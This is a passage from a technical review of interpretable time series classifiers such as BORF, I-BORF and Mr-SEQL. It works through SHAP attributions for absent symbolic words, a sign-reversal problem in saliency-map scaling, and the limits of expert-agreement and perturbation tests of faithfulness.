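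BORF treats a window as too flat to normalise if its standard deviation is at most 0.15 times that of the whole series. It sets every value in such a window to zero, which gives a word such as "1111". Spinnato and colleagues tested this rule on the same 42 datasets as their other settings. Without it, median accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.807 and median running time rose from 18 to 26 seconds, because noise in the flat windows produced many more distinct words. Removing dilation reduced accuracy slightly less (by 0.010) and shortened the running time by 10 seconds.

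With this rule, a word depends on values outside its window. In a GunPoint series with a standard deviation of 1, a window counts as flat if its own standard deviation is at most 0.15. A single faulty reading of 20 would raise the standard deviation of the series to about 1.9 and the limit to about 0.29, so windows with small movements far from the fault could count as flat and lose their original words. According to its documentation, aeon's *BORF* sets the ratio to 0 by default, so anyone who wants the published behaviour has to change it to 0.15.

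### Measuring a count against the average

An absent word has a count of zero, so its contribution is always zero too. To give absence a value, BORF's explanations use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. In general, SHAP reveals the features to the model in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected score. For a linear model whose features we treat as independent, the result is simple:

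SHAP value = weight × (count − average count)

The average comes from a background set of series, such as the training set. For example, a model might have an intercept of −0.2 and three words, with a positive score meaning Gun.

| Word | Weight | Count | Average count | Contribution | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
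| Sum | | | | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The contributions and the intercept add up to the score, 1.1. The SHAP values add up to the difference between this score and the average score of the background series. That average is −0.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Both lists are exact, but they rank the words differently. C is the most important word by SHAP value, although the series doesn't contain it. Most series contain C, which lowers their scores by 0.9. Because C is absent here, no part of the series can be marked to show its effect.

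The value of a pattern's absence depends on the background. Suppose half of the background series are Gun and half are Point, and the two classes have different average counts.

| Background | Average counts of A, B, C | Average score | SHAP values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | 1, 1, 1 | −0.6 | 0.8, 0, 0.9 |
| Gun only | 2, 1, 0 | 1.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Point only | 0, 1, 2 | −2.3 | 1.6, 0, 1.8 |

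The model, the series and the score are the same in all three rows, yet the SHAP value for the absence of C is 0.9, 0 or 1.8, depending on the background set. It is 0 when the background is other Gun series, because lacking C is not unusual among them. Someone who wants to know why the series is not a Point would choose the last row. An explanation that reports SHAP values should therefore name its background set. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) write in *TSHAP* that the effect of this choice remains understudied for time series.

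A less obvious difficulty is that every window gives exactly one word. The series in this example have equal length and give three words each, so a series that lacks C must have more of another word. We can therefore add 0.9 to all three weights and subtract 2.7 from the intercept without changing the score of any series. The weights become 1.7, 0.6 and 0, the intercept becomes −2.9, and the score is still −2.9 + 3.4 + 0.6 = 1.1. But with both classes in the background, the SHAP values are now 1.7, 0 and 0, which attributes the whole difference from the average score to the presence of A and none of it to the absence of C.

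Ridge regression selects small weights from such equivalent sets because of how the method is defined, not because of anything about guns or hands. BORF also transforms the counts before fitting the weights, so the exchange is no longer exact. Still, "there is more A than usual" and "there is no C" may describe the same windows, so a person should hesitate to count them as separate reasons.

The transformation is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large counts: 0 stays 0, 1 becomes 0.88, 2 becomes 1.44 and 10 becomes 3.00. Leaving it out lowered the median accuracy by 0.020 in the tests on 42 datasets. The transformation also makes absence matter more relative to repetition, because the step from no occurrence to one is larger than the step from one to two. If every background series contained each word once and the weights stayed the same, the SHAP value of A would fall from 0.8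 to 0.45, and that of C only from 0.9 to 0.79.

### Drawing the missing pattern

To show what an absent word looks like, the program has to use windows from other series. The 2023 version of BORF averaged all the training windows that had produced the word. The later version draws the medoid, the window with the smallest total distance to the others. Averaging can blend different shapes into one that never occurred, which the medoid avoids because it is an actual window from a series.

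Spinnato and colleagues demonstrate this on Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, the dataset of three artificial shapes that Senin and Malinchik also used. They take a series that BORF correctly classified as a cylinder. In its saliency map, the most important points are near the centre, and the edges are mostly noise. Beside the map, they draw the most important absent pattern, "0112", which climbs steadily from low to high.

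A second picture gives the global explanation for the same word. One half shows the medoid in dark grey over the other training windows with that word in light grey, to show whether the word has one shape or several. The other half plots each series as a dot, positioned by its class and how often the word occurs in it, and coloured by SHAP value. The word is common in bells, which rise gradually. A high count moves the prediction towards Bell, and a low count or none moves it towards Cylinder or Funnel.

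The local explanation is incomplete without the global one. The absence of a slow climb is a reason to reject Bell, but funnels also lack one, so the explanation for why the classifier chose Cylinder over Funnel has to come from other words.

The colours in the global picture add less information than they seem to. Because the model is linear, all series with the same count of a word get the same SHAP value for a given class, and the sign changes once, near the average count. The dots mainly show how the counts differ between the classes. If the counts for bells and cylinders overlapped widely, the word would be weak evidence by itself, however strong its colours were.

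Some absent patterns are harder to interpret than a slow climb. In 2023, Spinnato and colleagues explained a model's prediction of a household's power use, which was a number rather than a class, from five channels of data. For one sub-meter, the most important absent pattern was U-shaped, and its absence strongly indicated higher consumption. For another, the absent patterns fluctuated too quickly for the researchers to interpret, and they suggest leaving such patterns to an expert in the field.

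A word may also be absent even though the series contains almost the same pattern. For example, if one segment's average lies just above a breakpoint, the program writes "0122" instead of "0112". The SAX distance does not help find such near misses, because it treats neighbouring letters as equal. With an alphabet of three, 36 of the 81 four-letter words, including "0112" itself, are at distance zero from "0112". A better check would be to search the series for the stretch most similar to the medoid and plot the two together. If they look alike, the explanation should not present the pattern as absent.

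The method in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* explains a trained classifier partly through rules about short stretches that a series must or must not contain. One such rule could be "Cylinder, if there is a plateau and no slow climb." This is easier to follow than a list of SHAP values, but a yes-or-no rule doesn't show that BORF's score is a sum in which other words can outweigh a missing one.

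### A scaling factor that can reverse the colours

BORF's saliency map covers the words that are present. It gives each point a raw value first:

raw value = sum over all present words of (SHAP value × number of the word's windows that use the point)

As with Mr-SEQL, long windows add more colour than short ones. The 2023 paper corrects the total by multiplying every raw value by the same factor:

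factor = sum of the SHAP values of the present words / sum of the raw values of all points

The values on the map then add up to the total SHAP value of the present words, and the absent words go into a separate list. In the example with A, B and C, the map would add up to 0.8, and the absent words in the list would account for the other 0.9. BORF's pictures show only the most important absent pattern of each channel, so a reader also needs the total for all absent words to know how much of the decision the map leaves out.

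The factor can go wrong when some words support a class and others oppose it. Suppose a series contains two words that each occur once and do not overlap. One has a SHAP value of 1.0 and covers 4 points, and the other has a SHAP value of −0.9 and covers 16.

| Word | SHAP value | Points | Raw value per point | Raw total | Final value per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.0096 |
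| Second | −0.9 | 16 | −0.9 | −14.4 | 0.0087 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 20 | | −10.4 | |

The factor is 0.1 / −10.4, or about −0.0096, and because it is negative, it reverses every sign. The points that supported Gun now have the colour for Point, and vice versa, although the final values add up to 0.1 as intended. If the second word had a SHAP value of −0.25 instead, the raw values would add up to zero and the program would have to divide by zero.

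A reversal is possible because words cover different numbers of points. If every word covered the same number, counting repeated windows each time, the factor would be 1 divided by that number and always positive. BORF's windows for a GunPoint series range from 4 to 128 points, and its words can occur any number of times, so a reversal remains possible. It would affect all points equally, so the strongest colours would stay in the same places. The centre of the cylinder would still be bright, but a person could not rely on its colour to tell whether it supported the class.

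The printed formula has no exception for a negative factor. The aeon documentation lists no method for drawing the map, so people who use BORF through aeon have to program it themselves. They can avoid the problem by dividing each word's SHAP value equally among the points of its windows before adding up the values. In the example, each of the first word's 4 points would get 0.25, and each of the second word's 16 points would get about −0.056. The map would add up to 0.1 without rescaling, and every sign would be right.

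Words that are present but rarer than usual cause a different confusion, which this correction does not fix. Suppose that C, which has a weight of −0.9, occurs once in a series and three times on average. Its SHAP value is −0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.8, so the map colours its one occurrence as support for Gun, even though that occurrence lowers the score by 0.9. The support comes from the two missing occurrences, which, like a wholly absent word, have no place on the map. It would be clearer to colour the occurrence by its contribution, −0.9, and to list the average contribution of C, −2.7, beside the map, so that readers can subtract the second from the first to get the SHAP value.

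### When the readings are unevenly spaced

SAX treats all the values in a segment alike, which makes sense only if they are equally far apart in time. Hospital measurements, for example, often are not. I-BORF (Irregular Bag-Of-Receptive-Fields), which Spinnato introduced in September 2026 in *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification*, gives each reading a weight δ equal to the time since the previous one. The first reading gets the same weight as the second. The average of a segment becomes

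average = (δ₁x₁ + … + δ_q x_q) / (δ₁ + … + δ_q)

and the mean and standard deviation of the window use the same weights. If the readings are evenly spaced, the weights cancel and I-BORF gives the same words as BORF.

Suppose four readings of a patient's heart rate are 60, 100, 65 and 65, taken 9, 1, 5 and 5 hours after the previous reading. To make a two-letter word, BORF averages the readings in pairs, which gives 80 and 65. After normalisation these are 0.47 and −0.47, just beyond the breakpoints at ±0.43, so the word is "20", which represents a fall. I-BORF weights each reading by the hours since the previous one, so the reading of 100 counts for only one hour in twenty. The averages are then 64 and 65, or −0.06 and 0.06 after normalisation, and the word is "11", without the fall that the brief peak produced in BORF's word.

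Spinnato tested I-BORF on 15 datasets with missing values or uneven sampling, from health care, mobility, activity recognition and other sensors. I-BORF had the best average rank of eight methods on macro-averaged F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of its series that the classifier finds with the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and the macro average is the mean over the classes. BORF's earlier results on these datasets came from a model made of decision trees, so Spinnato also ran BORF with ridge regression to separate the effect of the time weights from that of the classifier.

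| Method | Mean F1 on 15 datasets | F1 on Alembics-Bowls-Flasks | Mean F1 on the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BORF with decision trees | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| BORF with ridge regression | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| I-BORF | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier results comes from the change of classifier. When both versions used ridge regression, adding the time weights raised the score on eight datasets, left it unchanged on six and lowered it on one. Alembics-Bowls-Flasks alone accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other 14 datasets is under 0.02. Spinnato's conclusion that no single dataset drives the improvement therefore holds only for the number of wins. I-BORF also trails far behind on some datasets, including one where it scored 0.44 and the decision-tree method LightGBM scored 0.77.

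The large gain on Alembics-Bowls-Flasks makes sense because its three classes differ in how the curve is stretched along the time axis. All three dip and recover, but an alembic falls fast and recovers slowly, a flask falls slowly and recovers fast, and a bowl is symmetrical. A method that uses only the order of the readings misses most of this. If the classes are equally common, a program that gave every series the same label would score 0.17, and four of the eight methods scored exactly that.

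The explanations mostly fit these shapes. For one alembic, the map is strongest in the early-to-middle part, where the curve drops quickly to its minimum. The most important absent pattern is a slow decline, which Spinnato links to flasks. For one flask, the map is strongest on the rise after the valley, and the absent pattern is a slow rise, as in an alembic. In both cases the map and the absent pattern reflect the same fact, since a curve that drops quickly cannot also drop slowly.

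The description of the global plots contradicts this by associating slow declines with alembics and the reverse with flasks. The local description fits the shapes of the curves better, so the labels in the global description are probably swapped.

I-BORF takes account of time only within a window. Each window contains a fixed number of readings, so a window of eight may span eight minutes for one patient and two days for another, and the map gives both the same word if the curves look alike. Word counts also depend on the number of readings, so a patient measured every ten minutes produces about six times as many words per hour as one measured hourly. A high count may therefore reflect how often staff took readings more than how the illness progressed.

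The weights also rest on the assumption that a reading represents the time before it. Spinnato warns that this may be wrong for momentary events and for measurements that a clinician decided to take. If a nurse measured a heart rate of 100 because a patient had just felt faint, and the previous reading was nine hours earlier, I-BORF would treat the pulse as having been fast for all nine hours. The method also does not explicitly model which values are missing. Spinnato leaves measuring the quality and stability of the explanations to future work.

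## Do the highlighted places match what experts know?

Researchers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing the places it highlights with those an expert would point to. The SAX-VSM and Mr-SEQL papers do this on real data. Some of their comparisons are informative, but others were almost certain to show a match.

### Gun drawing and coffee

In GunPoint, an actor who draws the gun has to lift the hand above the holster and reach down before aiming, which leaves a small bump near the start of the series. An actor without a gun lets the hand drop slightly too far at the end, which leaves a dip. Le Nguyen and colleagues mapped the words of a SAX-only Mr-SEQL model onto one series from each class, and the words highlighted both places. In the 2018 version of the work, they also coloured all the series together. The colour was concentrated on the drawing movement in the Gun series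 and on the final dip in the Point series.

Senin and Malinchik had earlier found much the same result when they compared SAX-VSM's top words with an expert's notes on stills of the actors. The best word for Gun covered the extra movements needed to lift and aim the gun, and the best word for Point covered the dip. The second-best word for Point came from the start of the series, where the hand rises without the bump. SAX-VSM could show the missing bump on the series because a smooth rise took its place.

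The Coffee dataset contains infrared spectra of Arabica and Robusta coffee, each with 286 values. SAX-VSM's two top words fell on the parts of the spectrum that correspond to chlorogenic acid and caffeine, which are known to cause differences in flavour. Mr-SEQL's maps marked the parts for the same two compounds.

Ye and Keogh had already found the same distinguishing movements in GunPoint with shapelets, and the chemists who recorded the coffee spectra had reported the same intervals using a different statistical method. The agreement still rules out some gross errors. For example, a program that shifted its colours by 30 points would probably have marked the raised arm instead of the holster.

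An expert's agreement with the highlighted places is weak evidence of what a particular classifier used. The Gun and Point classes differ at both ends of the series, so a classifier could rely on one end alone, and an expert would still accept a map that marked both. A program that ignored the classifier and highlighted the places where the average Gun and Point series differ most would probably satisfy the same expert.

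### Matches that are easy to find

Senin and Malinchik also tried SAX-VSM on the outlines of leaves from six species of maple and oak. It misclassified 10.7% of the test leaves, compared with 40.9% for a nearest-neighbour method that can stretch the series to align them. They matched its top words to features that botanists use, such as lobes, pointed tips and serrated edges. But a leaf's outline consists of little else, so almost any highlighted stretch would have a botanical name. The match would be more convincing if a botanist had been asked beforehand which parts separate these six species.

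A climate study in the 2018 paper has the same weakness. Le Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell temperate sites from others, using a year of daily measurements of the carbon dioxide that ecosystems release. Mr-SEQL's map for the temperate sites was strongest around months 2 to 4, which they linked to buds opening in spring. For the other sites it was strongest around months 6 to 9, when temperate sites show a large peak and a steep decline that the others lack. They concluded that the maps generally agreed with established ecological knowledge.

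The classifier behind these maps got 10 of the 31 test sites wrong, compared with 14 for labelling every site as non-temperate and 7 for a nearest-neighbour method. The highlighted periods also cover about half the year, and the researchers could explain each one by the presence or absence of an event during it, so they could probably have found an ecological reason for most maps.

### Six hundred jumps

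Le Nguyen and colleagues' most thorough case study is of the countermovement jump, a common test of leg power. The athlete stands with hands on hips, squats until the knees are at 90 degrees, jumps as high as possible and lands on both feet. A jump doesn't count if the athlete bends the legs in the air or stumbles on landing, so a program that records results should detect these faults.

Ten participants wore a motion sensor on one foot. Each made 20 acceptable jumps, 20 with bent legs and 20 with a stumble. The sensor's Bluetooth connection dropped twice, which left 598 recordings. The classifiers received only the total acceleration, combined from three directions and measured 1,024 times a second.

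The researchers trained on 70% of the participants and tested on the other 30%, so no one's jumps appeared in both sets. This is a stricter test than a random split, in which a classifier can do better by learning how a particular person jumps. They prepared the data in three ways. The first kept the full recordings, which were 1,231 to 6,710 values long. The second cropped each recording to the jump itself, and the third also resampled the cropped jumps to 500 values each. The table shows the error rates of some of the classifiers on the test jumps.

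| Classifier | Full recordings | Cropped | Cropped and resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr-SEQL with SAX words | 0.123 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| WEASEL | ran out of memory | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Random forest on 19 summary features | 0.251 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| Support vector machine on the same features | 0.195 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional neural network (FCN) | needs equal lengths | needs equal lengths | 0.045 |

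These rates fit a test set of 179 jumps, in which Mr-SEQL made 22, 10 and 5 errors. It did best on the full recordings, where it had to ignore the time before and after the jump without help. WEASEL did better once the researchers removed that time. But all 179 jumps came from three people, so one unusual jumper could have changed the rates considerably.

An expert in jumping technique and wearable sensors then assessed how well each method could be interpreted. The reasons for right and wrong answers remained largely unknown for WEASEL, BOSS and the methods based on summary features. Mr-SEQL's maps marked where a participant stumbled and where the legs bent in the air. The expert found these maps particularly useful alongside the map of a normal jump, and thought they could help teach athletes which part of a movement to correct.

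This is better evidence than the GunPoint maps, because the task is real and the faults occur at known points in the jump. But it's still one expert's opinion. Le Nguyen and colleagues don't name the expert, and they say they collected the data and understand it well, so it's hard to tell how independent the judgement was. They don't report how many maps the expert looked at or disagreed with. The published maps show three jumps by one person, from the cropped and resampled data on which the classifiers made the fewest errors. It's also unclear which model produced these maps, because the researchers attribute them to the SAX-only model in the text but to the model that adds SFA words in the caption.

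The expert also had nothing to compare the maps with. Almost anyone who knew that a jump ended in a stumble would approve of a map that highlighted the landing. Approval would be stronger evidence if several experts preferred Mr-SEQL's maps in a blind comparison, where they were mixed with maps from other methods and with random stretches of the same length.

### A new insight about landing?

One highlight surprised the expert. In the stumbling jumps, the map also marked the first spike of the landing. This suggested that acceleration just after first contact differs between a good landing and a stumble, which Le Nguyen and colleagues report as a new insight.

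It may be one, but the way SAX works allows another explanation. Suppose the sensor gives 0, 0, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 for a clean landing and 0, 0, 8, 4, 0, 0, 8, 4 for a landing followed by a stumble. The first four values are identical. With four-letter words and an alphabet running from "a" (lowest) to "d" (highest), the clean landing becomes "bdbb" and the stumble "adad". The second spike raises the window's average from 1.5 to 3, so the zeros before the first spike fall further below it and change from "b" to "a". A classifier could learn a weight for "ad", and the map would then colour the first spike even though the foot hit the ground the same way in both landings.

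The participants also stumbled on purpose. A person who plans to stumble may land differently from the start, and that difference would not help anyone recognise an accidental stumble. Overlaying the first landing spikes of both kinds of jump, without normalising each window, would test the first explanation. Testing the second would require recordings of accidental stumbles.

### When the model is barely better than chance

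Spinnato and colleagues chose a much harder task for BORF. The FingerMovements dataset contains brain recordings from one person who was about to press a key, and the classifier has to predict which hand will move. Each series has 28 channels, one per scalp electrode. BORF classified 56 of the 100 test series correctly, using a separate count for each channel. The other twelve leading classifiers in their comparison got between 47 and 58 right.

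Guessing by coin flip would get 56 or more right about 14% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that BORF had learned anything about hand movements. BORF still produced a full set of explanations. For one left-hand series, the map was spread over the whole recording, with the strongest support in the channels CPz, CP2 and CP4. In half of the channels shown, the most important absent pattern was "20", a fall from high to low.

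An expert might well approve of that map, because even-numbered electrodes such as CP2 and CP4 sit on the right of the head, and the right side of the brain mainly controls the left hand. But a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels would also produce weights, maps and absent patterns, and some of its maps would mark the right side by chance. BORF's explanation accounts for the classifier's score whether the labels were real or shuffled. When the score hardly predicts the hand, the explanation can help someone look for faults in the model, but it is poor evidence about the brain.

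Spinnato and colleagues used the explanations to change the model. A plot of "20" across the dataset suggested that the pattern had opposite meanings in O2, at the back of the head, and in some channels near the front and middle. They first added up the word counts of all 28 channels, which raised the accuracy to 0.58. They then added up the counts for the two channels at the back separately from the other 26 and reached 0.61, higher than any classifier in their earlier comparison.

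The researchers describe no separate validation data for choosing between these versions. They report all three accuracies and compare them with the other classifiers' test scores, so the test scores may have guided the choice. There is a reason for the grouping, since the two electrodes at the back are far from the rest. Random guessing would get 61 or more series right only about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes that the researchers had settled on one version beforehand. The gain over the original model is five series. The researchers could test whether it is real by choosing the grouping through cross-validation on the training series and using the test set once.

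The improvement is also odd from an expert's point of view. Adding up the channels discards which side of the head a pattern came from, and that should be among the most useful clues to which hand will move. Perhaps the separate counts gave BORF too many features to learn from so few series, or the extra correct answers may have been luck.

### Newer applications

Recent medical work uses symbolic words or similar features. *Time Series Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using the Light-Adapted Electroretinogram* (2025) includes WEASEL among its classifiers for recordings of the eye's electrical response to light. The explanations were expected to highlight the parts of the wave that contributed most to the diagnosis. *SHISMA* builds on BORF to search for gene networks specific to a cell type, using measurements of gene activity over time.

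*Interpretable EEG biomarkers with bag-of-waves* (2026) replaces the letters with a dictionary of typical waveforms learned from brain recordings. A logistic regression on the waveform counts came within a few points of a random forest on two-class dementia tasks and beat it on a three-class task. On another dataset, the dictionary included periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that recur at regular intervals and that neurologists already look for. The program found them without class labels, so nobody had steered it towards them. Neurologists can also check waveforms more easily than letters, because waveforms can be drawn directly over the recording.

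In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) put SAX-style letters inside a neural network and applied it to sleep stages, machine faults and animal sounds. They tested its maps by masking time points and using artificial series with known answers, so their results concern faithfulness more than agreement with experts.

### What people understand from a map

A user study can test whether people learn anything from an explanation, which an expert's approval does not show. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated classifier. Each series was a random curve with an added peak for one class or an added valley for the other. The random curve also had peaks and valleys, so participants needed the coloured map to find the added one. They practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted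 20 more without it.

Some participants saw maps that marked the right place, and others saw maps shifted partly to one side.

| Overlap of the map with the right place | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 85% | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.54 |
| 55% | 0.53 |

Guessing would give a score of 0.50. Even with fully correct maps, many people scored close to that, while others did very well. Only 14 of 51 could name the peak or valley when asked what the classifier used. The random curve sometimes hid the added shape, so a perfect score may have been impossible, but this doesn't explain why so few people could describe the rule.

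The maps showed where to look, but participants had to work out the shape themselves. A list of symbolic words could describe the shape, since "acb" at the marked place would indicate a peak. Baer and colleagues did not test this, and their participants were not experts in any of the fields the curves came from. To test it directly, researchers could give one group the map alone and another the map with the matching words and small plots of the shapes those words represent, then ask both groups to predict new decisions.

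A comparison with expert knowledge should include difficult datasets. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) reports a user study of explanations based on time and frequency. The researchers left out two datasets because people would have found the important features very hard to tell apart. This made the answers less noisy but removed the cases where people would need the most help.

Asking people to rate an explanation cannot replace this kind of test. Baer and colleagues also collected ratings, but people who gave higher ratings predicted the classifier's decisions better only in the group with fully correct maps. In the other groups, participants' satisfaction with the maps did not indicate how well they understood the classifier.

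## Do the highlighted places matter to the classifier?

The words' contributions add up exactly to a linear classifier's score. A map of time points is made by spreading those contributions over the series according to a convention, so it still needs to be tested. Researchers test such maps by altering the highlighted points and measuring how much worse a classifier performs.

### Altering the points with the highest ranks

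The test has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the unaltered training series.
2. Rank the time points of every test series by their values on the map.
3. Alter the top 20% of the points in each test series, classify the series again and record the accuracy. Continue with 40%, 60% and so on.
4. Start again with the original test series, this time altering the points from the bottom of the ranking upwards.
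5. Compare the two sets of accuracies.

With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Share of points altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The area under each curve summarizes its row in one number. With steps of 0.2, it is 0.2 × (half the first value + the four middle values + half the last value), which gives 0.61 for the first row and 0.76 for the second. A smaller area means a larger loss of accuracy, so the highly ranked points matter more to the classifier and the map passes the test. The second row is necessary because almost any alteration causes some errors. Without it, a fall in accuracy could mean only that the classifier is sensitive to noise.

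In 2020, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim applied this test to Mr-SEQL's map and two other explanation methods in *A Model-Agnostic Approach to Quantifying the Informativeness of Explanation Methods*. One was a class activation map, which reads the importance of each point from the last layers of a neural network. The other was LIME, a post-hoc method that alters a series many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions. They used GunPoint, Coffee, the recordings of jumps, the heartbeats of ECG200 and the artificial cylinders, bells and funnels. They measured the damage by the accuracy of three "referee" classifiers: Mr-SEQL itself, WEASEL and ROCKET, which fits a linear classifier to the output of many random filters.

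On GunPoint, all three referee classifiers lost more accuracy when noise was added to the points that Mr-SEQL's map ranked highest than to those it ranked lowest. On the jump dataset, the three maps were nearly equal, with Mr-SEQL's slightly ahead for two of the three referees. LIME was so slow that the researchers ran it on only these two datasets.

The noise in this study was weak. In an example from the researchers' slides, it changes one highlighted value from 257 to 258 and another from 405 to 400. Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the method with its default settings on ten artificial datasets. On four of these, the method did not distinguish between any of the maps, even between a random map and one that marked exactly the right points. On another, a random map shared the top score and the correct map shared the lowest. The 2020 results are therefore only weak support for Mr-SEQL's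 map.

### Mr-SEQL's map against its rivals

The later study, *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, replaces the highlighted values in four ways instead of adding noise to them. Two of the replacements are averages, either of all values at the same time point or of all values in the dataset. The other two are random numbers with the same mean and spread as one of those two sets of values. The study uses up to five classifiers as referees and excludes any that don't classify the dataset accurately enough.

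Nguyen and colleagues combine the results into a score called explanation power. For each referee and replacement, they rescale the areas so that the best map gets 0 and the worst gets 1. They average each map's rescaled areas, rescale the averages in the same way and subtract the result from 1. The best map for a dataset therefore always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0. With a single referee and replacement, maps with areas of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 would score 1, 0.5 and 0, although their areas hardly differ.

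The table shows some of the results for 15 real datasets. SHAP here works on the series instead of the word counts. It hides parts of the series in many combinations and divides the change in the classifier's output among those parts.

| Map | Jumps | GunPoint | Coffee | Mean of the other 12 | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on ROCKET | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SHAP on Mr-SEQL | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
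| GradientSHAP on a neural network | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| LIME on Mr-SEQL | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Random map | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mr-SEQL's own map | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Mr-SEQL's own map had the lowest mean of the nine maps in the study. It did worse than the random map on nine datasets and came last on five. SHAP applied to Mr-SEQL beat Mr-SEQL's own map on every dataset, though only narrowly on GunPoint.

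The map did well on the jumps, GunPoint and Coffee datasets, the same three where expert knowledge had supported it. Those case studies therefore make the map look better than it is.

### Why the map may have scored so low

Part of the reason is that the referees are mostly other classifiers, so the score measures whether the highlighted points matter to classifiers in general. If Mr-SEQL relied on one part of a series and ROCKET on another, a map that was faithful to Mr-SEQL would score badly. On three of the five datasets where its map came last, Mr-SEQL was not accurate enough to qualify as a referee under the study's rule. A test of faithfulness would use the classifier that the map explains as the only referee.

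This can't explain every result. On ECGFiveDays, a dataset of heartbeats, Mr-SEQL had an accuracy of 1.00 and qualified as a referee. Its own map scored 0.00, while SHAP applied to Mr-SEQL scored 0.91. Mr-SEQL had clearly found something useful, and other classifiers responded to the places that SHAP identified.

Ranking the points by absolute value may have contributed, because it gives evidence against the correct class as much weight as evidence for it. If a Gun series contains a word with a contribution of −0.3, destroying that word raises the score for Gun by 0.3. The test then treats an informative stretch as unimportant, or even as harmful to alter. Ranking by signed contributions to the predicted class would avoid this.

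The test's design also favors SHAP, which finds important stretches by hiding them and recording how the output changes, much as the referees do afterwards. If hiding a stretch creates a new word with a large weight, SHAP includes that effect. Mr-SEQL's map can't, because it covers only words already in the original series. Nguyen and colleagues do not measure how much each of these causes contributes.

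The random map's highest-ranked points are scattered over the whole series, so altering them can destroy many more words than altering the points on a map that correctly marks one short movement. In a GunPoint series with a window of 16 points, altering a block of 15 points in the middle affects 30 of the 135 windows, or 22%, while altering 15 randomly scattered points affects about 83%. This may help to explain the random map's score of 0.81 on GunPoint, but scattering alone does not guarantee a good result, since the random map came last on all ten artificial datasets. A fairer baseline would highlight random stretches of the same length as those on the map under test.

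### When the altered values change other letters

Even with suitable referees, words make the test difficult to interpret, because SAX normalises each window as a whole. Take the window 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, which gives "abdc", and change two values at a time:

| Change | New window | Normalised averages | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5 | −1.22, −0.41, 1.22, 0.41 | abdc |
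| Replace 7, 9 by 5, 5 | 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 7, 5 | −1.31, −0.15, 0.44, 1.02 | abcd |
| Replace the final 7, 5 by 5, 5 | 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 5, 5 | −1.18, −0.32, 1.39, 0.11 | abdc |
| Replace the final 7, 5 by 9, 9 | 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | −1.25, −0.59, 0.75, 1.09 | abdd |

Flattening the peak changes the last letter from c to d, although the last two values are still 7 and 5. They now have the highest average in the window, so they get the highest letter. Replacing those last two values with 5, the mean of the original window, does not change the word, but replacing them with 9 does.

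Suppose "abdc" has a large weight and a map gives all eight points the same colour. If a test replaced the last two points with 5, they would appear unimportant, because the altered window would still be in the range that "abdc" stands for. They would appear important if the test replaced them with 9, which would put the window outside that range. Both results would be correct for the replacement used.

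Altering the series also creates words. If flattening the peak changes "abdc", with a weight of 0.8, to "abcd", with a weight of −0.3, and neither word occurs in any other window, the score falls by 1.1. Only 0.8 of that drop comes from losing the original word. Replacing a longer stretch causes the same problem at its edges. If a program replaces 30 points with one constant, the windows that lie partly inside the replaced stretch contain an artificial jump, and the classifier may have weights for the resulting words.

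With a linear model, the program can separate these effects by listing the words that disappeared and the words that appeared after each alteration, with their contributions. These contributions account exactly for the change in the score. Nguyen and colleagues record only the accuracy, which combines the two effects and doesn't change until a series is assigned to a different class.

### The class and the replacement value

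The choice of replacement matters for other classifiers as well. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five explanation methods on two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, with four datasets from the UCR archive. Their replacement values included zero, random numbers, local averages and constants from −2 to 2. They altered up to half of each series in steps of 2%, recording the network's probability for the class at each step.

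They score a map by the average gap between two curves, the probability after altering the lowest-ranked points minus the probability after altering the highest-ranked ones. A perfect map would score close to 1 and a useless one about 0. No replacement method worked best across all datasets and classifiers. On FordB and Wafer, for example, random numbers worked relatively well with InceptionTime, whereas zeros or local averages worked better with ResNet.

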